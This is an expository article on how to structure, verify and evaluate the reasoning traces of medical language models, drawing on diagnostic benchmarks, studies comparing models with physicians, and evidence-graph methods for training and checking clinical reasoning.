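# Checkable Reasoning in Medical Language Models: How to Structure It, Verify It and Judge It Before Clinical Use

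## What makes a medical model's reasoning checkable

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, including a good deal about medicine, and it can then summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis or answer a question about a drug. Some developers train a model further on medical texts, and others adapt a general-purpose model. In their review of the field, *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) count both kinds as medical language models because they define the term by the model's job in a clinic.

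A model can answer a question at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Users at first obtained traces by asking for them. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long traces before they answer; OpenAI's o1 series was an early example. The model produces both the trace and the answer by predicting text, so the trace can contain errors of its own and may not record how the model arrived at its answer. Sim and Chen distinguish the reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, from the reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic that led there, and complain that most work on medical models looks only at the outcome.

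A model's training data doesn't include information about a patient who came in this morning. Retrieval can supply some of it. A search program finds relevant documents, such as the patient's notes, a drug database or a clinical guideline, and adds passages from them to the model's input. A checker can also compare the model's claims with retrieved passages. *Med-PRM* (Yun et al., 2025) does this, using passages from guidelines and research literature to test each step of a reasoning trace. Retrieval doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, since a model can misread or ignore a passage.

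When several diseases could cause a symptom, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of candidates that they narrow through examination and tests. In *MedPRMBench*, a collection of medical reasoning chains for testing programs that detect errors, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect this list to rank diseases by danger as well as likelihood, and to include every dangerous disease that doctors could treat. In their example, sudden chest pain, a chain that considers only a failing blood supply to the heart makes an error, because the same pain can come from a tear in the aorta, a clot in the lung or a collapsed lung under pressure, and any of these can kill.

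Medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, the wider activity to which the differential belongs. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite Young and colleagues (2018) on this point and adopt a working definition. They define clinical reasoning as combining information from different times and sources, keeping it up to date, and using it to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem that leads to defensible decisions about tests and treatment. The definition covers only reasoning from documents, and it allows for later entries in a hospital record overruling earlier ones.

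### Five properties

Someone who calls a model's reasoning transparent may mean that it is structured, correct at each step, grounded, faithful, or possible for a clinician to check in the time available. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

Reasoning is structured when it separates findings, inferences and conclusions and shows which supports which. To test this, two careful readers can each list the findings that a given conclusion rests on. If their lists differ, the reasoning is not structured. Numbering the steps is not enough, because numbers show only their order. Using the word "because" is not enough either. Wu and colleagues give the example of a step stating that a patient has hypertension because the blood pressure is high. Hypertension means high blood pressure, so the step has the form of an inference and contains nothing false, but it uses the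 conclusion to support itself.

A step is correct when what it asserts is true and follows from what it relies on. A tidy layout does not prevent false statements or bad inferences. In one case from *MedPRMBench*, a 37-year-old man has pain in his upper jaw from a lesion 3.5 mm across. The reasoning chain uses size to distinguish between two similar bone tumours, osteoid osteoma, which usually has a core smaller than 15 mm, and osteoblastoma, which usually has a larger one. The chain takes the measurement from the record and shows its argument in full, but it converts 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm (35 mm), a tenfold error, and therefore favours osteoblastoma.

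A missing necessary step is harder to notice than a wrong one. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a 45-year-old woman with a suspected clot in the lung needs a scan that uses an injected contrast dye, which can harm the kidneys or provoke an allergic reaction. In the faulty chain, she is recorded as having no known allergies and goes straight to the scan. The chain leaves out a question about earlier reactions to contrast and a new test of her kidney function, although her last test is three months old. A reader who checks only whether each sentence is true could easily miss these omissions.

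Doctors also differ about which steps are correct. Wu and colleagues had two physicians independently judge each of 5,763 steps from 1,000 cases, and the two agreed on 84.7% of the steps. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50.5%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.847 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may slightly overstate how much the physicians agreed, since both physicians in each pair worked from the same machine-proposed labels.

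A step is grounded when the patient's record or an identified medical source supports it, which a checker can confirm by searching the record or opening the source. A step can be true without being grounded. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so its level in the blood shows how well they work. Suppose a step states that a patient's creatinine is normal and contrast dye is therefore safe, but the record contains no creatinine result. Even if the patient's kidneys are healthy, Wu and colleagues rightly count the step as an error, because the model had no evidence for it. A step can also cite a real entry and still be wrong. The woman with the suspected clot has a creatinine result of 1.0 mg/dL on file, but it is three months old, so a step that cited it as her present kidney function could be mistaken.

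A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Readers judge plausibility from the text, but faithfulness depends on what happened in the model, so a trace can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jiang and colleagues take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued in 2020 that it comes in degrees, reasoning that a strict pass-or-fail standard is unrealistic and of limited practical use.

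Suppose a young man has textbook signs of appendicitis, with pain low on the right side of the abdomen, tenderness, fever and a raised white cell count. A model gives the diagnosis, and its trace cites all four findings. Each step is correct and grounded. But if the referring doctor had written "appendicitis?" at the top of the letter, and the model gives a different diagnosis once that word is deleted, then the trace has left out something that drove the answer. Jiang and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of steering in general-purpose models in 2023. Rereading the trace would not reveal it. Someone has to change the input or the trace and see whether the answer changes. Faithful reasoning can also be bad reasoning. If the slip from millimetres to centimetres did lead a model towards osteoblastoma, the trace that contains the slip is faithful to that extent.

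In *MedOmni-45°*, a safety benchmark for medical reasoning models, Ji, Guo and colleagues define faithfulness differently, as alignment of the reasoning with both the model's response and medical facts. By that standard, the osteoblastoma trace fails because its arithmetic is wrong, while the appendicitis trace could pass even though it omits what decided the answer. A reader who sees a high faithfulness score therefore needs to check which definition the researchers used.

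A clinician's ability to check the reasoning in the time available depends as much on the clinician and the setting as on the trace. An assessor can test this by giving clinicians traces that contain known errors, allowing them the time they would have on a working day, and counting the errors they miss. Reasoning that is good in every other respect can still take too long to check. For example, ten correct steps might take an afternoon to verify if each cites a different long guideline by title alone.

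How easily a model's reasoning can be checked probably depends more on the length of the patient record than on the length of the reasoning trace. Questions in *MedPRMBench* average 917 characters, which a doctor can reread in about a minute. ER-Reason, a set of emergency department records that Jiang and colleagues describe, holds 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients, or about seven notes each. Invented findings take the most work to catch in the longest records, because a checker can confirm that a finding is present from one entry but has to search the whole record to confirm that it is absent.

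### One invented blood result

Another case from Wu and colleagues illustrates all five properties. The patient has an immature teratoma, a rare ovarian cancer that contains both mature and embryonic tissue. Patients are mostly young, with a median age of 24.5 among the 64 women studied in *Imaging in gynecological disease (29)* (Landolfo, Froyman and colleagues, 2025). Certain tumours raise the blood level of a protein called alpha-fetoprotein (AFP). Step 5 of the reasoning chain includes an AFP result that is not in the case description, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it. The chain still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. Wu and colleagues planted the error to test whether checking programs would detect it.

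The chain has some structure because its steps are numbered, so a checker can name the faulty one. The numbering is more useful if steps 8 and 9 are marked as depending on step 5, because a checker who strikes out step 5 can then see at once that both are in doubt. Without those marks, the checker may delete the invented result but keep the conclusions drawn from it.

The final diagnosis is correct, so the chain would pass a test that compared only final answers. It is also reasonable to mention AFP when discussing an ovarian tumour, but the diagnosis alone doesn't show whether a patient's AFP is raised. Landolfo and colleagues had AFP results for 34 of their patients, and the level was raised in 22. A model that guessed a raised AFP for every patient with this tumour would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time.

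Grounding fails because a search of the case description finds no AFP result. This matters even though the diagnosis is right, because doctors rely on the test. Nearly all yolk sac tumours, another cancer that arises from the ovary's germ cells, raise AFP. In the single-centre study *Ultrasonographic and clinicopathological features of pelvic yolk sac tumors in women*, all 16 patients had raised levels. A high result would make a doctor consider a yolk sac tumour, alone or mixed with teratoma, and a normal one would make it less likely. Doctors also use AFP after surgery to judge whether treatment has worked and whether the tumour has come back. If someone copied the invented figure into the notes, it could become the baseline for judging those later results.

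A reader cannot tell from the chain's wording whether it is faithful. The question hardly applies here, because the researchers introduced the error by editing the chain. If a model had written step 5 unprompted, an assessor could remove the AFP result and ask for the diagnosis again. The assessor would also have to remove it from steps 8 and 9, so that the model could not pick it up there. A changed diagnosis would suggest that the model had relied on the invented result. An unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because the model might never have used the result, or the other findings might have been enough without it.

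A doctor with the short case description could quickly catch the error by looking for the AFP result. In a real patient's full record, the same search would take much longer, and the doctor would have less reason to start it if the diagnosis already looked right. Requiring every test result in a trace to link to its laboratory entry would make the error easier to spot, because step 5 would have no entry to link to.

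### The order of work

An assessor first decides which claims someone must be able to check, and whether checking them is worth the effort when a hospital could measure patients' outcomes directly. The assessor then structures the reasoning so that those claims are separate, because nobody can verify a step they can't pick out of a paragraph. Next, the assessor checks the steps and conclusions, then tests whether the stated reasons affect the answer. After scoring the reasoning as a whole and finding out whether clinicians can catch the remaining errors, the assessor considers the legal and practical conditions for using the system on patients.

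## Why check the reasoning when results can be measured

If patients do better when their doctors use a model, a hospital may see little point in paying anyone to read the model's reasoning. That view was easy to dismiss while models were poor at diagnosis, but much less so after *Science* published two studies in 2026 in which models beat physicians.

### How well models now diagnose

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has several language-model agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the results and settle on a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduces the SDBench benchmark and tests MAI-DxO on it. In SDBench, the doctor or program has to ask for the findings that an exam question would supply all at once, and the benchmark adds up the estimated cost.

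Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The gap depends on how much help the physicians had. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better than a doctor*, gives a further figure of 22% for physicians without reference materials, so textbooks and web searches seem to have added about 14 percentage points. The comparison also left out specialists, although a hospital would normally refer cases this hard to a specialist or a team. Including them would probably have narrowed the gap further.

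Much of MAI-DxO's performance comes from the models it uses. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft says its AI surpasses doctors' diagnosis in complex cases* that it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 model alone scored 78.6% at an estimated cost of $7,850, while MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,397. MAI-DxO's main advantage at that setting was its lower cost. With a budget close to o3's, it scored 85.5%.

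The other *Science* study began as a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, with hundreds of physicians as the baseline. The experiment closest to hospital work used the records of 79 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and said they couldn't tell for more than four lists in five.

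At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 52 of the 79 patients (65.8%), while the two physicians did so for 43 and 38. By admission, when everyone had more information, the counts were 63 for o1 and 60 and 54 for the physicians. The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and three at admission. The published version and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) give the triage figures as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

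Brodeur and colleagues overstate the performance when they describe it as superhuman in every experiment. On five patient-management cases, o1-preview's median score was 86%, clearly higher than the 34% for physicians with conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 40.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

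Their experiment on written reasoning is the most relevant one here. Physicians used a ten-point rubric to score how well the model and earlier groups of doctors had documented their reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 responses and attending physicians on 28 of 80. Yet the model did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which matter most for safety because they are so dangerous that a doctor must exclude them. However, the sample was small, and the model's median was already high, at 92% of these diagnoses.

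Neither study shows that patients live longer or recover faster. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the MAI-DxO simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is only now studying real patients, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly decide which patients need care first, where to send them and what to do immediately, and that diagnostic accuracy is often secondary. They call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the decision onward.

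### What a good score can hide

A model's test score is useful to a hospital only if it predicts how the model will do on the hospital's own patients. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question, they searched a large hospital's records for ten progress notes in which a doctor had put the correct answer, a drug or diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. This gave them ten real cases that called for the same knowledge as the exam question.

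GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam, at 54%, but got 48% of the real cases right, so a hospital that chose between the two by exam score would have picked the one that did worse on real cases. GPT-4's accuracy was still only 29% on the real cases that matched exam questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would handle the matching patient correctly.

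Some of the drop has ordinary causes. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. The exam also provides a list of options, unlike a clinic, and every model's exam score fell as the researchers added more options. Matching cases by their answer is also a rough way to find similar patients. The finding supports testing models on real cases, which people who care only about results also want. It doesn't specifically support reading a model's reasoning.

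In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models work through a medical problem or exploit statistical patterns in their training data. They replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing and choose the new option, while one that has learned to pair certain symptoms with certain answers is likely to pick one of the wrong diagnoses still on the list. Accuracy fell, but the drop overstates how much the models had relied on patterns, because even a sound reasoner would find it harder to reject every option than to recognise the right one.

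A model can also reach the right diagnosis after a poor start. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 standard cases, from the differential to the final diagnosis and management. The models were weaker at the differential than at any later stage. Jiang and colleagues describe the recurring fault as premature closure, settling on one disease while others are still possible.

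Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, does little damage in a written case because the decisive test result appears in the next paragraph anyway. In a hospital, someone has to suspect a torn aorta before anyone orders the scan that would show it. It is uncertain how often premature closure by a model would lead to a missed test in practice. When Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which test to order next in published cases, it chose the correct one 87.5% of the time, and only 1.5% of its choices would have been unhelpful.

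Much of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the weakest model in Rao and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024. Critics of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, a 2026 stress test in *Nature Medicine*, also complained that newer versions had already replaced the models it covered. The complaint is fair about the numbers, since a current model might not lose 43 points between exam and clinic.

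However, the pattern persisted beyond at least one generation of models. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, included ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got every matching question right, but on questions that described a patient and asked for a judgment, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician.

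Most of the errors that remain when models get the facts right also seem to be errors of reasoning. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 11 models for hallucinations, which they define as outputs that are false, illogical or unsupported by medical evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to mistakes about cause or time rather than gaps in knowledge. Treating a three-month-old creatinine result as today's would be a mistake about time. Further medical training may not fix such errors, since the four models specialised for medicine gave hallucination-free responses a median of 51.3% of the time, against 76.6% for the seven general ones.

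In the same study, prompting the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons and raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.6% to more than 97%. A hospital gets that improvement whether or not anyone reads the steps, which is some support for leaving reasoning traces unread.

### The case for judging by results

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They gave aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works, and psychiatrists still don't agree on why lithium steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing of whether an intervention works deserves more trust than an account of why it should. A hospital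 that accepts a less accurate AI system to get explanations is holding software to a standard it doesn't apply to drugs.

Treatments backed by good explanations have also killed people. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. An expert who checked each step of the reasoning for prescribing those drugs would probably have approved it. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate.

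Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021) that the methods then in use for explaining an AI system's decision about an individual patient were not reliable enough to reassure a doctor that the decision was right. A heat map might show which part of an X-ray had influenced a program without showing what about that part mattered, and the viewer would assume whatever explanation seemed sensible. They wanted developers and hospitals to rely on thorough validation of performance instead.

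This argument is stronger for language models in one respect, because their traces can be plausible without being faithful, and a clinician who reads one can become more confident in a wrong answer. A trial comparing clinicians with and without the system would include that harm in its results, along with the time spent reading traces and the cases in which clinicians ignored good advice.

Alaa and colleagues describe the view that evaluation should look at a model's effect on clinical decisions. They reply that this typically requires a model embedded in a health system, which most researchers can't arrange. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system can arrange this, so the usual practical objection to trials applies less to hospitals than to university laboratories.

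Unlike a heat map, a reasoning trace contains statements, and a checker can compare many of them with the patient's record, even if they played no part in the model's answer. London's and Ghassemi's arguments are strongest against trusting an answer because its explanation sounds right, and much weaker against checking facts and inferences one at a time.

### Where results are not enough

A trial reports how a group of patients fared, but a clinician has one patient, whose true diagnosis nobody yet knows. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, consider a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. It flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia (95% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't (90% specificity). They argue that a doctor can't tell from these figures whether a particular patient has pneumonia.

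Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The program flags 95 of them, along with 90 of the 900 who don't, so a flag is right about 51% of the time. This measured rate is useful, but it is an average across all flagged patients. To separate the 95 from the 90, the doctor needs more information about the particular patient, which a trace can sometimes supply. For example, if the trace includes a fever that the patient never had as a reason for the flag, the doctor has grounds to doubt it.

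A clinician can check a patient's record to see whether the model invented a fever, but nobody can look up whether a drug will work in a given patient. This difference limits the comparison that someone who favours trials could make with aspirin, which doctors also prescribe without knowing in advance which patients it will help. Checking the reasoning therefore helps when the model's mistakes show up in its trace and the clinician has time to find them, but not when wrong answers come with traces that look as good as those for right answers. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians actually find the mistakes that appear in the trace.

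Trials can miss both rare diseases and rare errors. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 patients has about a 61% chance of including no one with it. After 1,000 patients without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Toma and Yusupov make the stronger claim that AI systems perform reliably only on common presentations and fail on rare, atypical ones. MAI-DxO's score of 83% on some of the hardest published cases is difficult to reconcile with so general a claim.

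As a partial remedy, developers can also collect rare cases with known answers, like those published ones, and test models on them without reading any traces. For rare cases that nobody has collected, the only protection left is to check each answer. That check is weaker than usual, because a doctor who has never seen the disease can confirm the findings but may not be able to judge the inference.

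Trials are also slow. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and *Science* published the results on the o1 series about nineteen months later. By that autumn, Microsoft was reporting its best scores with GPT-5.5. A randomised trial of patient outcomes would usually take longer, and by the time it ended, the hospital might no longer be able to buy the model tested. The complaint that stress tests are outdated therefore applies equally to favourable trials.

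An audit of reasoning can go out of date in the same way. If experts read 500 traces from one version and approve them, they have learned little about the next version. Only checking each answer against the patient's record as it arrives carries over to the next version, because that check doesn't rely on how earlier versions performed. Hospitals can also keep a tested version in service, rerun a fixed set of cases after every update, or continue counting results once the system is in use. For a tool used thousands of times a week, counting results may reveal a decline within days.

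Reasoning also needs checking because whoever takes responsibility for a decision must be able to give reasons for it. A patient can ask why she should have an operation. A doctor who takes over at night has to know what the plan depended on to change it when a new result arrives. American law also regulates some software less strictly if a clinician can review the basis for its advice.

A trial result can itself be a reason. Doctors often tell patients, "People in your situation lived longer on this drug," and that is a good answer. It isn't enough when the advice depends on something particular to the patient, such as an allergy or a failing kidney, because she may be able to point out that she has no such allergy. Even then, the doctor can take responsibility for the advice without a faithful trace, meaning one that shows what actually led the model to its answer. The doctor needs reasons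 that are true and sufficient, and can adopt them even if the model reached its answer another way. The demand is therefore easier to meet than it first appears, but the reasons must still be grounded in facts and the inferences from them must be correct.

### From note summaries to treatment advice

How much a model's reasoning needs checking depends on what the model is for. When a model summarises a patient's notes, the right answer is already in the record, and patient outcomes are a poor way to find mistakes. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, the patient is harmed only if they later receive penicillin, so most omissions of this kind would never appear in the outcome figures. A hospital also can't assume that a strong model will summarise notes well. BRIDGE, a benchmark of 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages, tested 95 models, and *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*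 reports that even the strongest proprietary ones remain unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday documentation. Each statement in a summary needs a link to its entry in the record, and someone needs to compare a sample of summaries with the full notes to find omissions, but a long reasoning trace is mostly unnecessary.

Judging by results works best for a program that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. A radiologist reads every image anyway, so the hospital soon learns which of thousands of images the program ranked wrongly. An explanation for each ranking would add reading time and little else. The hospital should still break the results down by type of patient, since Toma and Yusupov cite evidence that chest X-ray programs miss more disease in underserved groups, which a good overall average could hide.

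Whether measuring results is enough for suggested diagnoses depends on how the doctor uses them. If the model only adds candidates to the doctor's list, a bad suggestion leads to an extra test that soon shows it was wrong, so the hospital can count how often the suggestions were right. The danger is greater when the doctor stops looking because of a suggestion. The doctor then needs to see which dangerous diseases the model considered and which findings it used to rule them out, since Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest at early differentials.

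Treatment advice has the greatest need for both measured results and checked reasoning. Nobody can see how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment, so the hospital needs a trial to find out whether following the advice helps on average. But a first dose can do harm within minutes, and its safety often depends on a few facts about the patient. Before anyone acts on the advice, a clinician or a program should confirm that the allergies, current drugs and kidney results it relies on are in the record and up to date.

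## Putting the reasoning into an inspectable structure

To confirm that treatment advice is based on a current kidney test result, a checker first has to find the sentence about the kidneys and work out which conclusion depends on it. In a page of continuous prose, that can take longer than the check itself. Developers have tried several ways to structure the reasoning beforehand, and the easiest is to ask the model to do it.

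### Fixed stages in the prompt

*Structured Outputs Enable General-Purpose LLMs to be Medical Experts* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt (the instructions a model receives along with a question) that has seven headings. Under these, the model restates the question, recalls relevant medical knowledge, analyses the information, assesses risks, adds other useful details, suggests follow-up and cites reliable sources. It then writes a full answer. The method doesn't require training the model, so anyone who can type a question can use it.

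They tested the prompt on MedLFQA, a set of patients' questions that need long answers. Each question comes with a list of statements that a good answer must include and others that it may include. To calculate the factuality score, they take the percentage of required statements that the answer contains, subtract the percentage of all listed statements that it contradicts, add 100 and halve the result. An answer that contains 80% and contradicts 10% scores 85, and one that contains no required statements and contradicts no listed ones scores 50. Google's Gemma-7B scored 45.5 with no special prompt, 56.7 when told to think step by step and 85.8 with the seven headings. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.6, 77.7 and 83.5 under the same three conditions.

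Better reasoning may not explain all of the gain. The prompt also requires at least 400 words, and a longer answer has more room for the required statements. Guo and colleagues found that removing the analysis heading lowered Gemma-7B's score by 6.6 points, but swapping it with the follow-up heading lowered it by only 1.1. If each stage built on the one before, planning the follow-up before analysing the problem should have lowered the score more.

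In one of their own examples, the automatic scorer gave a useless answer a perfect score of 100. A patient who takes Zyrtec, an antihistamine, asks whether it is safe to add hydroxyzine. Under the first heading, the model correctly notes that both drugs are antihistamines and can cause drowsiness. The final answer then discusses hydrocortisone, a steroid, and warns against hydrocodone, an opioid, without mentioning hydroxyzine. The headings did not keep the answer on the subject, but they would help a human reader, who could compare the answer with the text under the first heading and see that the drug had changed.

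Results with other models are mixed. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) gave three models 36 teaching cases with and without MedPrompt, which combines worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and repeated runs with the answer options shuffled. With MedPrompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7% on choosing tests but fell from 71.1% to 56.0% on the differential diagnosis. Few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant, and MedPrompt changes more than the layout, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of layout. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, researchers added a "think" field for the model to fill in before its diagnosis. General models improved significantly, but reasoning models, which already write out their reasoning,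 hardly changed.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison in *AI Consilium*. They had eight models write second opinions on 190 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, both freely and in a structured clinical format. Structured final reports scored higher on average for seven of the eight models, with the clearest gain in advice on management. The choice of model mattered more than the format, though, so a hospital shouldn't expect headings to make up for a weaker model. Bokov and colleagues also warn that structured methods often use more computation, which can raise scores by itself. The better reason to use headings is that they make a trace easier to check.

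### A small evidence graph

In an evidence graph, each point is a clinical fact or a conclusion, and arrows run from each fact to whatever it supports. This shows which finding supports which conclusion, whereas headings only separate the parts of an argument.

Suppose a 68-year-old man sees his doctor because he is tired, and a model reads his record and suggests a diagnosis. Its reasoning, together with the findings in the record, gives this graph:

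- haemoglobin 92 g/L (low) + ferritin 8 µg/L (low) → iron-deficiency anaemia
- iron-deficiency anaemia + daily ibuprofen + black stools → bleeding stomach ulcer
- (nothing) → infection with *Helicobacter pylori*
- weight loss of 7 kg → (nothing)

The third line is an unsupported conclusion. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* often causes ulcers, so the claim would seem plausible in a paragraph, but the patient has had no test for it. The fourth line is an unused finding. It matters because weight loss and iron deficiency in a man of this age can be signs of bowel cancer. A program can find both errors without any medical knowledge by listing conclusions that no arrow enters and findings that no arrow leaves.

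The unused finding appears only because the graph includes the record's findings as well as the model's. If the model never mentioned the weight loss, a graph of the trace alone would leave it out. But loading a whole hospital record would fill the graph with unused findings, since most entries have nothing to do with today's question, so someone has to decide which findings need an explanation.

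If the patient never had black stools, which are a sign of digested blood, the graph would look the same and the ulcer would seem better supported than it is. To catch this error, the builder can require each finding to quote the record, so that a program can search for the quotation. But a search for "black stools" will also succeed if the doctor wrote "no black stools". A bad inference is just as hard to see, because an arrow from ibuprofen to pneumonia would look like any other.

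*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) measured how well a language model does the structural part of this checking. The researchers planted defects, such as circular support and arrows to points that don't exist, in 112 graphs of non-medical arguments. A conventional program finds every such defect in about a millisecond. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least 93% of each kind in all three runs, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same graph. It makes sense to use a program to check a graph's structure and reserve clinicians and step-scoring models for the medical content.

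A reasoning graph can have the right structure and still contain many errors. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) gave models general-knowledge questions already divided into sub-questions, and asked them to answer each one and draw the dependencies between them. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for the dependencies and 0.47 for the answers. The answer score counts words shared with a reference answer, so it penalises correct answers that are worded differently and probably exaggerates the gap. Models that have to build the whole graph themselves also miss more dependencies in longer problems. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% of the dependencies in two-step problems and 34% in four-step ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 92% to 81%.

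### Training on evidence graphs

A model rewarded only for correct answers may learn shortcuts that happen to reach them. To prevent this, *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds a reference graph for each of about 10,000 clinical cases and rewards the model for reproducing it.

Mu and colleagues start with exam questions and published case reports, and keep those that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly fewer than 8 times in 16 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes an explanation for each, with up to four attempts to reach the correct answer. When they compared 1,000 of these explanations with the papers the cases came from, the explanations contained, on average, 82% of the key evidence.

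Three other models break each explanation into triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "biopsy, confirms diagnosis of, invasive ductal carcinoma". A triplet enters the graph if at least two of the three models extract it. Next, a model picks the point closest in meaning to the correct answer, and a program follows the arrows backwards from there, keeping only what leads to the answer. Finally, the program removes shortcuts to produce the critical evidence graph. If there are arrows from A to B and from B to C, it deletes any direct arrow from A to C.

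Shorter links are easier to check. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) describes a system that applies the same idea to a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The system rejects a direct link from sluggish blood in the heart to a blockage in the brain because it has weak support. Instead, it connects the two through a clot that forms in the heart and travels to the brain. But deleting every shortcut can lose information, since a finding may support a diagnosis both directly and through an intermediate step.

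Training has two stages. Llama-3.1-8B first learns to imitate reasoning that a larger model has written out from the full graphs. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight responses to each case and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To score a response, another model extracts a graph from it and a program compares that with the critical evidence graph on three measures:

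- Node coverage is how closely, on average, each point in the reference graph matches its nearest counterpart in the response.
- Structural correctness is the share of the reference triplets that the response contains.
- Chain completeness is the share of the reference triplets that the response contains in one connected piece.

Suppose the reference is a chain of four triplets, and a response has the first, second and fourth, with node coverage of 0.9. Structural correctness is 3/4, but chain completeness is 2/4 because the fourth triplet doesn't count when the third is missing. With the published weights, the reasoning score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.775. Reasoning makes up 0.3 of the reward, the correct answer 0.6 and the format 0.1. A response with a correct answer and worthless reasoning can therefore score about 0.7, while one with perfect reasoning and a wrong answer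 scores 0.4.

The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks related to the training data and on three others. It also gives the score on MedCase, the only one of the six with open-ended questions. HuatuoGPT-o1 is an earlier medical reasoning model built on the same Llama model. The averages here are calculated from the individual scores, because the averages that Mu and colleagues print for MedCEG don't match those scores.

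| Model | Related benchmarks | Other benchmarks | MedCase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 53.4% | 16.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 48.3% | 62.4% | 18.4% |
| MedCEG after imitation | 53.2% | 61.9% | 28.7% |
| MedCEG after both stages | 56.9% | 64.5% | 31.6% |

Most of the improvement over Llama comes from training a small model to imitate text that much larger ones wrote. Reinforcement learning adds 3.6 points on the related benchmarks and 2.6 on the others. The graph seems to contribute to these gains, since Mu and colleagues report only marginal improvement when they rewarded the answer without the reasoning.

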